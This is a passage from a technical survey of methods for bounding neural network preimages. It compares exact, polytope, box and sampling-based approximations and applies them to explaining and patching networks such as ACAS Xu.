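The ranges l and u above cover every input in the region, but an over-approximation needs to cover only the inputs that lead to Y. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced Invprop, an algorithm that uses this fact to narrow the ranges.

It describes the over-approximation by half-spaces. For a chosen vector c, it looks for a number m such that c·x ≥ m for every x in WPre(Y). If g(x) ≥ 0 and γ ≥ 0, then

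c·x ≥ c·x − γg(x),

so any lower bound on the right-hand side over the whole domain is a valid m. The multiplier γ brings the output constraint into the calculation, and setting it to zero recovers ordinary bounds. Gradient ascent looks for the γ and the slopes that make m as large as possible. Many vectors c give a polytope with many sides, but without dividing the domain it can never be smaller than the convex hull of the true set.

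Invprop bounds the inputs of the neurons in the same way. Narrower ranges lower the upper lines and so tighten the output constraint, which may narrow the ranges again. In a variant of our example, let Y be the region y1 ≥ 2.25, where y1 = h1 + h2 + h3. The table shows the effect for a simplified version of the procedure, which uses each new inequality directly to narrow the ranges for the next pass.

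| Pass | What the previous inequality implies | New inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing yet, all units unstable | x1 + 7x2 ≥ 4 |
| 2 | x2 ≥ 3/7, so unit 3 is on | 19x2 − x1 ≥ 17 |
| 3 | the input to unit 1 is at least −21/38 | 45x2 − 6x1 ≥ 44.5 |
| 4 | x1 ≤ 1/12, and unit 1 is on | 26x2 − 12x1 ≥ 34.75 |
| 5 | x1 ≤ −35/48, so unit 2 is off | 2x2 − x1 ≥ 2.75 |

The last inequality is exact. The area falls from 6/7 after the first pass to 1/64 without any division of the square. For the region y1 ≥ y2, however, the feedback does not improve the approximation, because the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both belong to class 1, and every unit's input reaches its minimum at one of them and its maximum at the other.

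The narrowed ranges hold only for inputs that lead to Y, so using them directly to prove that an input leads to Y would assume the conclusion. To get an under-approximation with Invprop, one has to use complements, as in the parking comparison described earlier.

Kotha and colleagues tested Invprop on a controller with two inputs, looking for the states that lead to an obstacle ten time steps later. Chaining ten copies of the controller and its dynamics gives a 21-layer network. Invprop took 17.9 seconds and produced an over-approximation 1.46 times the size of the true set. The previous method, ReBreach-LP, took 42.9 seconds and produced one about 4,021 times the size of the true set. Much of this improvement came from repeated tightening, which reduced the volume by four orders of magnitude.

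For a drone with six inputs, Invprop took 214 seconds to find a box with a volume of 0.0000249. ReBreach-LP took 662 seconds to find one with a volume of 0.064, even after dividing the output region into 15,625 pieces. Kotha and colleagues describe this as a 257-fold improvement, but the two volumes differ by a factor of about 2,570. This ratio compares two over-approximations, so it doesn't measure how close Invprop's box is to the true set.

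They report that, with many inputs, Invprop works best for boxes, which need two half-spaces per input, and poorly for complicated shapes such as spheres. The time needed to tighten all the inner layers grows with the square of the number of layers, whereas for ordinary bounds it grows linearly, so they suggest applying the output constraint only to layers near the output. They also warn that dividing the input domain, as their method does, may not scale to higher dimensions.

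### Results on networks of different sizes

The *PREMAP* experiments range from the parking network to an image classifier. In the table, 2 × 64 means two layers of 64 hidden neurons. Each row gives the under-approximation for the largest domain tested, except the last, which shows one of several patches. VCAS is the aircraft system with nine small networks, Dubinsrejoin steers an aircraft back towards its leader, and MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. The target coverage was 0.9 for the first two rows and 0.75 for the rest.

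| Task | Hidden neurons | Inputs that vary | Coverage | Polytopes | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking (average) | 1 × 20 | 2 | 0.945 | 4 | 1.1 |
| VCAS (average) | 1 × 21 | 3 | 0.908 | 15 | 10.8 |
| Cartpole | 2 × 64 | 4 | 0.755 | 66 | 30.6 |
| Lunar lander | 2 × 64 | 8 | 0.751 | 97 | 76.2 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 2 × 256 | 8 | 0.750 | 677 | 589.9 |
| MNIST, all pixels ±0.09 | 6 × 100 | 784 | 0.751 | 563 | 365.6 |
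| MNIST, central 4 × 4 patch | 6 × 100 | 16 | 0.427 | 678 | 514.3 |

Matoba and Fleuret's exact method took 3,175 seconds on average for the parking network and 6,363 seconds for VCAS, and it couldn't handle the controllers. Over-approximations for the controllers took between 11 and 72 seconds on the same domains at a target ratio of 1.25.

In the last two rows, sixteen pixels that can take any value were harder than 784 pixels that can each change by up to 0.09, so the number of inputs doesn't determine the difficulty. Large changes make many more neurons unstable, and each adds relaxation error. The Lagrange multipliers were essential for the ±0.09 case, where coverage without them was only 0.165. At ±0.07, the method reached the target both with and without the multipliers, but they reduced the number of polytopes from 247 to 40.

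*PREMAP* also compares its method with an updated version of Invprop that produces both kinds of approximation. For Dubinsrejoin, Invprop reached a coverage of 0.441 in 361 seconds, while *PREMAP* reached 0.765 in 12.7 seconds. For Cartpole, *PREMAP* computed its over-approximation in 5.8 seconds and Invprop took 225 seconds, but Invprop's was tighter, with a ratio of 1.119 compared with 1.242 for *PREMAP*. On the parking network, the original Invprop was both faster and tighter for over-approximations. The two methods tighten different things, and the paper suggests combining them.

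*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extended the method, as PREMAP2, to convolutional networks. Its most effective change is to favour splitting the neurons whose relaxation errors affect the output most, because an even division of the samples doesn't indicate how much the bounds will improve. PREMAP2 also carries the consequences of a split back to earlier layers, and it draws new samples when repeated splits have left too few in a part.

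Another effective change is to add shortcuts. For example, if none of the samples in a part lead to Y, the program can drop that part from an under-approximation without computing its bounds, at worst losing some coverage. Dropping a part from an over-approximation for the same reason would be unsafe, because the samples might have missed inputs that lead to Y.

When Björklund and colleagues split on a neuron, they define each part by the neuron's actual input rather than by a plane that approximates the boundary. This avoids the error described above, as long as the test for whether an input belongs to a part checks the neurons. They also calculate confidence intervals for the estimated volumes. With 2,000 samples, these were less than one percentage point wide in most of their tests.

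Their main comparison used GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel. A patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels could take any colours, so 27 to 108 of the 3,072 input values varied. The task was to find the patch colours for which the network still gives the specified class. Each run had a ten-minute limit and a target coverage of 0.9. ProbSpec, a method by Boetius and colleagues, splits only on inputs.

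| Method | Fully connected: mean coverage | Fully connected: runs that reached 0.9 | Convolutional: mean coverage | Convolutional: runs that reached 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbSpec | 0.31 | 29% | 0.12 | 13% |
| *PREMAP* | 0.54 | 50% | 0.37 | 36% |
| PREMAP2 | 0.88 | 85% | 0.71 | 70% |

The results behind the mean of 0.71 are very uneven. Since 70% of the runs reached at least 0.9, the rest must have averaged at most about 0.27. Björklund and colleagues chose the weights of their splitting rule by trials on the same kinds of task, which may favour PREMAP2 slightly but is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

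On the controllers, PREMAP2 was faster than the original when both had to split on neurons. For Cartpole, it reached 0.776 in 21 seconds, while the original reached only 0.266 after ten minutes. But neuron splits are a poor choice for such small inputs. On Dubinsrejoin, PREMAP2 stopped at 0.465 after nearly ten minutes, while the original, using input splits, reached 0.751 in 183 seconds for the same range of inputs, although on different hardware.

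The traffic-sign convolutional network is the largest network in these experiments on which a method achieved useful coverage. Its layer sizes imply 33,664 ReLU units, 28,800 of them in the first layer. Each first-layer unit depends on a 3 × 3 window of the image, so changing a 6 × 6 patch can affect at most 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 of these units. The result therefore doesn't show that the method could cover a domain in which the whole image varies freely.

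Kotha and colleagues also applied Invprop to a much larger network, an object detector with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs, but only to check whether the network's answer stayed correct throughout a small region of inputs. Of 116 cases that the verifier α,β-CROWN couldn't settle immediately, it proved 48 on its own and 54 with Invprop added. The experiment did not measure how much of a weakest precondition Invprop could describe.

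## What do simple shapes and sampling offer instead?

Boxes are easier to read than other polytopes, and sampling can find them quickly even on large domains, where linear relaxations are often too loose to certify anything. But boxes fit slanted boundaries badly, and samples alone can't prove that every input in a box leads to the output region Y. The methods below all propose boxes and then check them. PreBoxes uses a verifier, which proves the result for the whole box, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe use random tests, which give statistical confidence.

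### What boxes gain and lose

A box gives each input its own interval. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) uses boxes in its rules about what a network should do. One of its rules gives an interval for each of four inputs, such as 0.61 to 0.78 for the first, and lists four values the output may take. A reader can check each input separately. The inequality 3x2 − x1 ≥ 1.5 from our small network is harder to use because the permitted values of x2 depend on x1. With eight inputs, a single inequality can involve all eight.

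Boxes fit slanted boundaries poorly. In the small network, the boxes x1 ≥ 1/2 and x2 ≥ 1/2 leave out a triangle of class 1 inputs with corners (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). One polytope describes this triangle exactly, but boxes can only approximate its slanted side with steps. The best arrangement of k boxes leaves k + 1 equal triangles uncovered, each with 1/(k + 1)² of the area. The boxes therefore cover k/(k + 1) of the triangle, so covering 99% of it takes 99 boxes.

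More inputs make this worse. On a regular grid, the uncovered layer along a slanted boundary is about as thick as one cell. With d inputs, halving that thickness takes about 2^(d−1) times as many cells along the boundary, which is 16 times as many for five inputs.

### PreBoxes

PreBoxes, the tool built by Liu and colleagues, first adds layers to the network so that the sign of one number shows whether an output is in the output region. For the condition y1 ≥ y2, this number is y1 − y2. If two conditions must both hold, the new layers take the smaller of their numbers, and if either is enough, they take the larger. Max pooling computes the larger number directly and the smaller one as min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b). By nesting these operations, PreBoxes can handle any combination of "and" and "or".

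The union rule would also let us treat the alternatives in an "or" separately, but this could miss boxes. In the small network, "class 1 or class 2 wins" is true on the whole square, although neither class wins on all of it.

PreBoxes then proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the domain into a grid of boxes.
2. Run the network on points along the boundary of each box, and discard the box if any of them fails.
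3. Merge neighbouring boxes that remain into larger ones, which may overlap.
4. Give the merged boxes to the verifier α,β-CROWN, starting with the largest. If it proves a box, skip any smaller ones inside it.
5. Sample the boxes that the verifier rejects or can't decide. If enough of the samples pass, divide the box further and return to step 2.

When the verifier finds a counterexample, PreBoxes places the new cuts on either side of it in every dimension, since other counterexamples are often nearby. The boundary test can only rule boxes out, because inputs inside a box may fail even if its whole boundary passes. The verifier catches these cases, so every box that PreBoxes returns is a precondition.

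On the small network, a 4 × 4 grid leaves seven boxes after step 2, if ties count as passes. These merge into two larger boxes, x1 ≥ 1/2 and x2 ≥ 1/2, which the verifier can prove, so the coverage is 6/7, or 86%. Further rounds don't help, because PreBoxes repeats the process only for merged boxes that failed verification, and it has already discarded the other nine grid boxes. An 8 × 8 grid raises the coverage to 45/49, or 92%.

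### How well PreBoxes covers the exact set

Liu and colleagues tested PreBoxes on over 20 networks and 23 properties from four benchmarks. They compared it with the first version of *PREMAP*, by Zhang and colleagues, on ACAS Xu with all five inputs varying and on Cartpole with a small and a large domain.

| Task | PreBoxes: coverage | First version of *PREMAP*: coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, three cases | 0.28 to 0.34 | 0.50 to 0.63 |
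| ACAS Xu, five other cases | 0.05 to 0.33 | 0 |
| Cartpole, small domain, push left | 0.602 | 0.752 |
| Cartpole, small domain, push right | 0.335 | 0.754 |
| Cartpole, large domain, push left | 0.805 | 0 |
| Cartpole, large domain, push right | 0.782 | 0 |

Average coverage on ACAS Xu was similar, 0.23 for PreBoxes and 0.20 for the other method, but PreBoxes always found something. On the large Cartpole domain, PreBoxes took about 20 seconds, while the other method found nothing in over half an hour.

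The large domain is about 400,000 times the size of the small one, mainly because it allows the cart's speed and the pole's angular speed to reach 100 instead of 1. At least one of these speeds exceeds 10 in 99% of the large domain's volume. A coverage of 0.8 in that domain is therefore weak evidence about coverage of the slower states in the small domain, where PreBoxes did worse.

For "and/or" properties on the full ACAS Xu domain, coverage after at most an hour ranged from 0.008 to 0.469. The boxes' average side length was between about 1,500 and 9,700, and Liu and colleagues argue that this makes even the low results far from trivial. But the average combines a distance of up to 60,760 with two angles and two speeds of at most 1,200. The distance accounts for 96% of the largest possible average, so the average gives almost no information about the other four inputs.

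PreBoxes can also handle networks with sigmoids, since it needs only a verifier that supports them. It was tested on two networks that estimate the size of database query results. As the number of varying inputs rose from four to six, its coverage fell from 0.999 to 0.931 on the first network and from 0.701 to 0.552 on the second. The time for the second network rose from 151 to 1,776 seconds.

Liu and colleagues note that the method requires a bounded domain and has not yet been shown to scale to more inputs. Dividing each input's range into five parts gives 15,625 boxes for six inputs, but about 95 trillion for 20.

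### How many random tests a box needs

Verifying a box can take a long time, because the problem is NP-hard. Random tests are much cheaper. Suppose that a share e or more of a box's volume doesn't lead to Y. A random input from the box then passes with probability at most 1 − e, and n independent inputs all pass with probability at most (1 − e)^n. If all n pass, we can say with confidence 1 − (1 − e)^n that the failing share is below e. For e = 0.1% and 99% confidence, we need

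0.999^n ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,603.

The size of the network and its number of inputs don't matter here. The 99% describes the test, not the probability that a particular box is good. A bad box has at most a 1% chance of passing, so on average up to 100 of 10,000 bad boxes may pass.

The test also rejects many good boxes. A box in which 0.05% of inputs fail, half the permitted share, passes all 4,603 tests only about 10% of the time.

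### Dividing the domain by sampling

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, introduced a method called ε-ProVe, which applies such tests while dividing the domain. It accepts a box if all n samples pass, rejects it if all fail, and otherwise cuts it in two and tests each part. It stops cutting when the boxes reach a minimum size. To make the guarantee hold for m boxes at once with confidence α, it uses

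n ≥ ln(1 − α^(1/m)) / ln R

samples per box, where R is the share that must pass. About 3,250 samples are enough for up to 10,000 boxes with α = 99.9% and R = 99.5%, and the experiments used 3,500.

On a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to find 335 boxes covering 78.5% of the domain. An exact count took almost four hours and showed that the true share was 79.1%. On a robot-navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe covered 64.7% of the domain in about a minute. The exact set covers an estimated 67.6%, based on sampling.

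Marzari and colleagues also checked all 252 boxes from another two-input network with an exact method. Only two contained any failing inputs, and in both, less than 0.05% of the inputs failed, well within the permitted 0.5%.

### RF-ProVe

ε-ProVe can produce thousands of boxes. RF-ProVe, the later method by Marzari and colleagues, aims for fewer by using a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a different random selection of the data. A decision tree compares one input with a threshold at each step, so every leaf, where a path of comparisons ends, is a box. RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network, trains the trees on them, and collects the leaves that contain only passing inputs. It then draws n = ln δ / ln R new samples from a leaf and keeps the leaf only if all of them pass. With δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, n is 1,379. When the estimated coverage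 reaches its target, the program stops.

In the table, the failing share is the measured percentage of the returned set that doesn't lead to Y.

| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Failing share | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | *PREMAP* | 66 | 75.5% | 0 | 32.4 |
| Cartpole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2.0 |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Lunar lander | *PREMAP* | 97 | 75.1% | 0 | 85.4 |
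| Lunar lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59.0 |
| Dubinsrejoin | *PREMAP* | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656.5 |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260.2 |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66.0 |

Only RF-ProVe reached the 90% target for Dubinsrejoin. PREMAP returns polytopes with slanted sides, although Marzari and colleagues say that all the methods return boxes and that the regions are therefore directly comparable. RF-ProVe needed fewer regions even with boxes, which makes its result more impressive. In a separate test on synthetic data with up to 30 inputs, coverage stayed above 75% and the failing share stayed below the test's 5% limit.

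The coverage theorem is much weaker than these results. Let D be the depth of the trees, ξ = 2^(−D) and N the number of inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the exact set consists of separate boxes whose sides are all at least kξ, for some k ≥ 3, the theorem guarantees coverage of at least ((k − 2)/k)^N. For k = 10 and four inputs, this is 0.8^4, or 41%. The theorem also guarantees that at most a fraction 1 − R of the returned volume fails.

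Few trained networks are likely to meet the theorem's first condition, because a set with a slanted boundary isn't a finite union of boxes. Even our small network doesn't meet it. The theorem also requires more than n/ξ^N training samples. With D = 5, as in the experiments, that is about 1.4 billion for Cartpole, but RF-ProVe used 20,000. The coverage figures in the table therefore come from sampled estimates, not from the theorem. ε-ProVe's coverage guarantee also applies only to unions of boxes.

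### Why the tests need new samples

The sample-size formula assumes that we chose the box before drawing the test samples. Suppose a network's answers are as irregular as coin tosses, and a tree divides 5,000 samples among 1,000 leaves, with five in each. About 1,000/2^5, or 31, of the leaves would contain only passing samples, yet half the inputs in each would fail. The samples are no evidence that other inputs in these leaves pass, because we selected the leaves for having only passing samples.

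RF-ProVe's results show the effect. When Marzari and colleagues left out the new samples, the failing share was 3.5% for the lunar lander and 3.4% for Dubinsrejoin, about seven times the permitted 0.5%. With new samples, it was 0.3% for both. Yet the published algorithm accepts a leaf without drawing new samples if the leaf already holds at least n training samples. The formula doesn't justify this shortcut, although leaves with so many passing samples are probably more reliable than small ones.

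One can correct for fitting by using more samples. *SAVER* (2024), which presents a toolbox for sampling-based verification, gives a sufficient number for sets fitted by convex optimisation, a class of problems that includes finding the smallest box around the samples. With p fitted numbers and a permitted error probability β, it is about

(1.58/e)(ln(1/β) + p).

For a box with eight inputs, p is 16, and the same 0.1% and 99% as before require about 32,600 samples instead of 4,603. Here e is the share of new samples that may fall outside the fitted box. The formula doesn't apply to RF-ProVe because a decision tree's search for good leaves isn't convex. Holding out some samples for testing, as in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025), works with any method of fitting the set.

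Testing many boxes requires another correction. RF-ProVe's δ of 0.001 applies to each box separately, and Marzari and colleagues consider forests with up to 32,000 candidate boxes. If they were all bad, up to 32 could pass on average. Dividing δ by 32,000 would reduce the chance of any bad box passing to at most 0.001, and would raise n only from 1,379 to 3,448. Unlike RF-ProVe, ε-ProVe includes a correction of this kind.

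### What a small failing share can hide

Suppose we propose the box x1 ≥ 0.4999 instead of x1 ≥ 0.5 for the small network. About 0.01% of the box fails, so it has a 63% chance of passing 4,603 random tests. The failing inputs form a thin strip along the decision boundary. If the network's inputs in use all have x1 = 0.49995 and a negative x2, every one of them fails.

With many inputs, sampling can miss a failing region that is wide and central. For 20 inputs, the box covering the middle half of every range has less than a millionth of the domain's volume. If the network failed everywhere in that box, the domain would still have a 99.6% chance of passing all 4,603 tests. These central inputs might be the ones the network receives most often.

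*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) describes a similar limitation in methods that estimate which states a system can reach. Their guarantees typically bound the probability of a violation rather than the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets, which is the farthest that any point in either set lies from the other.

If we know how often each input occurs, we can measure a region's probability instead of its volume. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples near the boundary to build regression trees, which divide the input space into candidate regions. From these regions they compute a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe. They tested the method on ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller.

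### Choosing between proof and confidence

| Method | Inputs inside the set | Inputs outside the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact computation | all proved to lead to Y | all proved not to | complete |
| PreBoxes | all proved to lead to Y | unknown | estimated from samples |
| RF-ProVe | most lead to Y, with high confidence | unknown | estimated from samples |

A system that acts on the answer without running the network needs a proof if a single wrong input could cause harm. High confidence about most inputs can be enough when a later step checks the result. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to mark the states from which a controlled system will stay safe. The method uses a forest like RF-ProVe's to find boxes of states that the network may have marked wrongly, and draws training examples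 from them. It checks every example before using it, so a box that also contains correctly marked states only wastes some samples. The finished network must still pass formal verification.

For a robot arm with six state variables, the approved region contained 69.9% of the states that stayed safe in simulation, compared with 49.0% when training relied on a search for individual counterexamples. For a cart and pole, the corresponding figures were 45.0% and 45.9%, but the average total time fell from 8,326 to 1,970 seconds. Clement and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in the region to the boxes, which fit the task's curved boundaries only coarsely, and suggest trying tilted boxes or polyhedra.

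## What does the input set reveal about a network's decisions?

The input set shows which inputs in the chosen domain lead a network to a given decision, including inputs nobody had thought to test. We can also use it to work out which features of a particular input were enough for the decision, and how small a change to that input would alter the decision. It doesn't show the network's internal steps or whether the decision was good.

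### Posing the question

Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a procedure for ACAS Xu that works for any classifier:

1. Choose the decisions to study. Each gives an output region, such as "the score for a strong right turn is the highest".
2. Fix the inputs that are not under study. For ACAS Xu, these are the other aircraft's heading and the two speeds, which leaves only its position free.
3. Compute the weakest precondition for every class.
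4. Plot the sets in different colours, or list them as intervals if only one input varies.

If we fix x2 at 0.3 in our small network, class 1 wins or ties when x1 is at most −0.6 or at least 0.2, and class 2 wins in between. The decision therefore changes twice as x1 rises from −1 to 1. If we fix x2 at −0.5 instead, the decision changes only once, at x1 = 0.5. A pattern we find at one value of x2 may therefore not hold at another.

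Even if we care about only one class, computing the input sets for the other classes shows what the network chooses instead. It also lets us check the result, because the sets must fill the domain and overlap only at ties. When the output is a number, intervals of outputs replace classes. For example, Forets and Schilling divided the output range of their parabola network from 0 to 20 into 20 intervals and computed the inputs that lead to each.

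If a set has more than two dimensions, we can plot slices or projections of it. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) uses both. A slice shows the points that are in the set when the other inputs are fixed at particular values. A projection shows the points that are in the set for at least one choice of the other inputs, so it can make the set look much larger than it is. In the small network, the projection of class 1's region onto x1 contains every value of x1, because the output is class 1 whenever x2 = 1. Some of the sets that Labbaf and colleagues computed for a network with 13 inputs filled the whole plot when projected, although they did not fill the input space.

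### What the ACAS Xu plots showed

In Sotoudeh and Thakur's plots, the aircraft receiving the advice is at the origin, and the colour of each point shows the advice when the other aircraft is there. Most of the advice looks reasonable. The network reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far away and advises a strong right turn when it is close by on the left.

However, in a band behind and to the left of the origin, the network advises a weak left turn, towards the other aircraft. It also advises strong left and strong right turns in small pockets within areas where it otherwise advises weak turns. The boundary between strong left and strong right is asymmetrical too, but this is suspicious only if the two aircraft are on parallel courses, because mirroring any other encounter changes the second aircraft's direction of flight.

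The plots show what the network does, but we need a separate standard to call any of it a mistake. Sotoudeh and Thakur judge the band by its geometry, since a turn towards another aircraft seems unsafe. But the ACAS Xu networks replace a lookup table, and the plots can't show whether the band came from training or was already in the table.

One could also draw such a plot by running the network on many points and colouring the gaps between them to match. Sotoudeh and Thakur object that nobody knows in advance how many points are needed. A pocket that is 1% as wide and 1% as high as the plot can fit between the points of a 50 × 50 grid. It covers 0.01% of the area, so 10,000 random points would miss it 37% of the time. The exact method finds every pocket in the slice, up to rounding errors. However, the eight slices that Sotoudeh and Thakur timed are only a sample of the possible headings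 and pairs of speeds, so the method would miss a pocket that lies between slices.

### Patching the network

Sotoudeh and Thakur then tried to remove the suspicious features by changing a few weights, which they call patching. A patch specification lists regions of inputs and the advice the network must give in each. The advice must change in some regions and stay the same in others.

Each requirement covers infinitely many inputs, so training on examples can't guarantee it. Checking the corners of the linear regions would again be enough, but changing a weight usually moves the regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur solve this by giving the network two copies of every weight. The first copy determines which units are on. The second computes the values that pass from layer to layer, and only this copy is patched, so the linear regions and their corners stay where they are.

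The program changes one weight at a time. The scores at each corner are then affine functions of the change δ, so the requirement at that corner holds for an interval of δ values. The program sorts the endpoints of these intervals to find the value of δ that lies in the most intervals. It does this for every weight in a layer, makes the best change and starts again.

In our small network, suppose we want class 2 to win or tie wherever both inputs are between 0 and 0.3, and every input with x1 ≥ 0.7 to stay in class 1. We change only the constant in the second score, from 1 to 1 + δ. The corner (0.3, 0.3) requires δ ≥ 0.2, and the corner (0.7, 0) requires δ ≤ 0.4. The other corners give no stricter bounds, so δ = 0.3 meets the whole specification. But it also moves some inputs that the specification doesn't cover, such as (0.55, −0.5), from class 1 to class 2.

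For ACAS Xu, there were often well over 30,000 corners. Sotoudeh and Thakur changed five weights for each patch, which took between 5 and 24 seconds per weight on average. They also tested each patch on a second slice, in which both aircraft flew 50 km/h faster.

| Patch | Constraints met in the patched slice | Constraints met in the faster slice |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pockets | 99.6% → 99.994% | 99.3% → 99.7% |
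| Remove the band | 99.6% → 99.98% | 99.7% → 99.8% |
| Make the boundary symmetrical | 88.5% → 97.0% | 88.9% → 95.6% |

The figures start high because most of the constraints only require the network to keep its advice. The violations are more informative. The patches removed about 98%, 95% and 74% of them in the patched slice, and roughly 57%, a third and 60% in the faster slice. These are shares of corners rather than of area, and a tiny linear region can have as many corners as a large one.

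In the faster slice, the symmetry patch had the side effect of creating a small region of strong right turns where the network had otherwise advised a weak left turn. This region was visible in the plot but not in the slice's percentage, which still rose. The method does not prevent such side effects, because its guarantee covers only the slice in the specification, while the changed weights affect all five inputs.

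The two copies of the weights can also make the network discontinuous, which an ordinary ReLU network never is. Suppose a unit computes max(x, 0) and we add 0.1 to its constant in the second copy only. The unit then returns 0 when x ≤ 0 and x + 0.1 when x > 0, so its output jumps by 0.1 at x = 0.

### Which features were enough

People often want to know why a network made one particular decision. A possible answer is a list of features that were enough for it. Let x be an input for which the decision is Y, and let S be some of its features. S is sufficient if

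{x' in X : x' agrees with x on every feature in S} ⊆ WPre(Y).

The slice of the domain on the left must lie wholly inside the weakest precondition. At the input (0.8, 0.3), class 1 wins. Fixing x1 at 0.8 guarantees class 1 whatever x2 is, but fixing only x2 at 0.3 does not, since class 2 wins at (0, 0.3). Class 1 also wins at (0.3, 0.3), but fixing either feature alone does not guarantee it, because class 2 wins at (0.3, −1) and (0, 0.3).

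Labbaf and colleagues call this an abductive explanation. Programs usually find one by freeing the features one at a time and using a verifier to check whether the decision could now change. If it could, the program fixes that feature again. The result may depend on the order. At (0.8, 0.7), fixing either x1 or x2 is enough, so the program keeps whichever feature it tries to free last.

Sufficiency differs from importance, which many popular methods measure. One of them, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline input. It multiplies the change in each feature by the average slope of the output with respect to that feature, along the straight line between the two inputs. In a ReLU network the slope is constant within each linear region, so a finite sum gives the exact average. Sotoudeh and Thakur used the exact values to show that the usual sampling approximations were not accurate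 enough, and the official implementation then switched to a more precise sampling rule.

If the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (0.8, 0.3), class 1's lead in our network rises from −1 to 1.2. The lead has a slope of 2 in each feature along the whole path between them, so x1 gets a score of 1.6 and x2 gets 0.6. This gives x2 27% of the credit, even though no value of x2 could have changed the decision. Both results hold because the scores divide up the increase in the lead, whereas sufficiency concerns only which class wins.

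### The smallest change that alters the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a nearby input for which the decision would have been different. The nearest one is the closest point outside the weakest precondition. For (0.8, 0.3), this is the corner of class 2's pentagon at (0.5, 0), about 0.42 away. That corner is a tie and still belongs to class 1's set, but the network outputs class 2 at points arbitrarily close to it. For (0.3, 0.3), the nearest such point is (0.25, 0.25), 0.07 away, so that decision is much easier to overturn.

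A set of features is sufficient exactly when no counterfactual leaves all of them unchanged. At (0.8, 0.3), x1 alone is sufficient, so moving x2 alone can't change the decision, but lowering x1 to just under 0.2 changes it.

Which boundary point is closest depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the changes in the two features instead of using the straight-line distance, every boundary point between (0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.3) is equally close to (0.8, 0.3), with a total change of 0.6. In practice, the features may also have different units, and some, such as a person's age, may be impossible to change.

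If the other class's region is a list of polytopes, we can use standard optimisation to find the point in each polytope nearest to the input, then take the closest of these. If we have only approximations of the region, the nearest point of an over-approximation gives a lower bound on the distance, and the nearest point of an under-approximation gives an upper bound. In our earlier comparison, we approximated class 2's region, a pentagon, with a triangle inside it and a square around it. From these we can conclude that the distance from (0.8, 0.3) to the region is between 0.3 and 1.21.

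As a related use, Forets and Schilling suggest computing the inputs whose outputs lie close to a decision boundary and checking by hand whether the network's uncertainty about them is justified. But a narrow lead doesn't always mean that a small change to the input would alter the decision. Dividing both of our network's scores by 100 would shrink every lead to 0.03 or less without moving the boundary.

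### Regions as explanations

A list of sufficient features covers very few inputs. For example, fixing x1 at exactly 0.8 leaves only a line segment, which has no area. Several methods look for a larger region around the input that a person can still read.

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, build such regions from the on/off states of the units. They take an input whose output is in a convex region Y and record which units are on. The inputs that share this pattern and have outputs in Y form a convex precondition, one of the pieces of the exact set. They also look for shorter patterns and use the verifier Reluplex to prove that these still guarantee an output in Y.

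In our network, unit 1 is off and units 2 and 3 are on at both (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3). Both inputs are therefore in the same linear region and get the same explanation, which is the part of that region where x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5. This part covers 37% of class 1's region, but our network has only seven linear regions. Gopinath and colleagues warn that in larger networks, a complete on/off pattern may apply only to the original input and a few others very close to it.

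Labbaf and colleagues allow regions of any shape. Their "space explanation" of a class is a formula that guarantees the class for every input satisfying it, so the region it describes is a precondition. They compute it with interpolants, which Dathathri and colleagues applied one layer at a time. A is the condition that the input equals the given example, and B is the condition that the whole network chooses a different class. A solver proves that A and B contradict and extracts the interpolant from the proof. For (0.3, 0.3), one possible result is x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5.

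The formula x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5 shows that a higher x2 can make up for a lower x1. If we use intervals instead and widen the one for x1 first, we get the box x1 ≥ 0.2 and x2 ≥ 0.3. If we start with x2, we get the box x1 ≥ 0.3 and x2 ≥ 0.2. The region defined by the formula contains both boxes.

Labbaf and colleagues compared the approaches on a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 medical features and has one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The table gives averages per example.

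| Method | Features no longer fixed to one value | Equations and inequalities | Solver calls | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient features | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Intervals, starting from sufficient features | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Interpolation, starting from the example | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Interpolation, starting from the intervals | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 |

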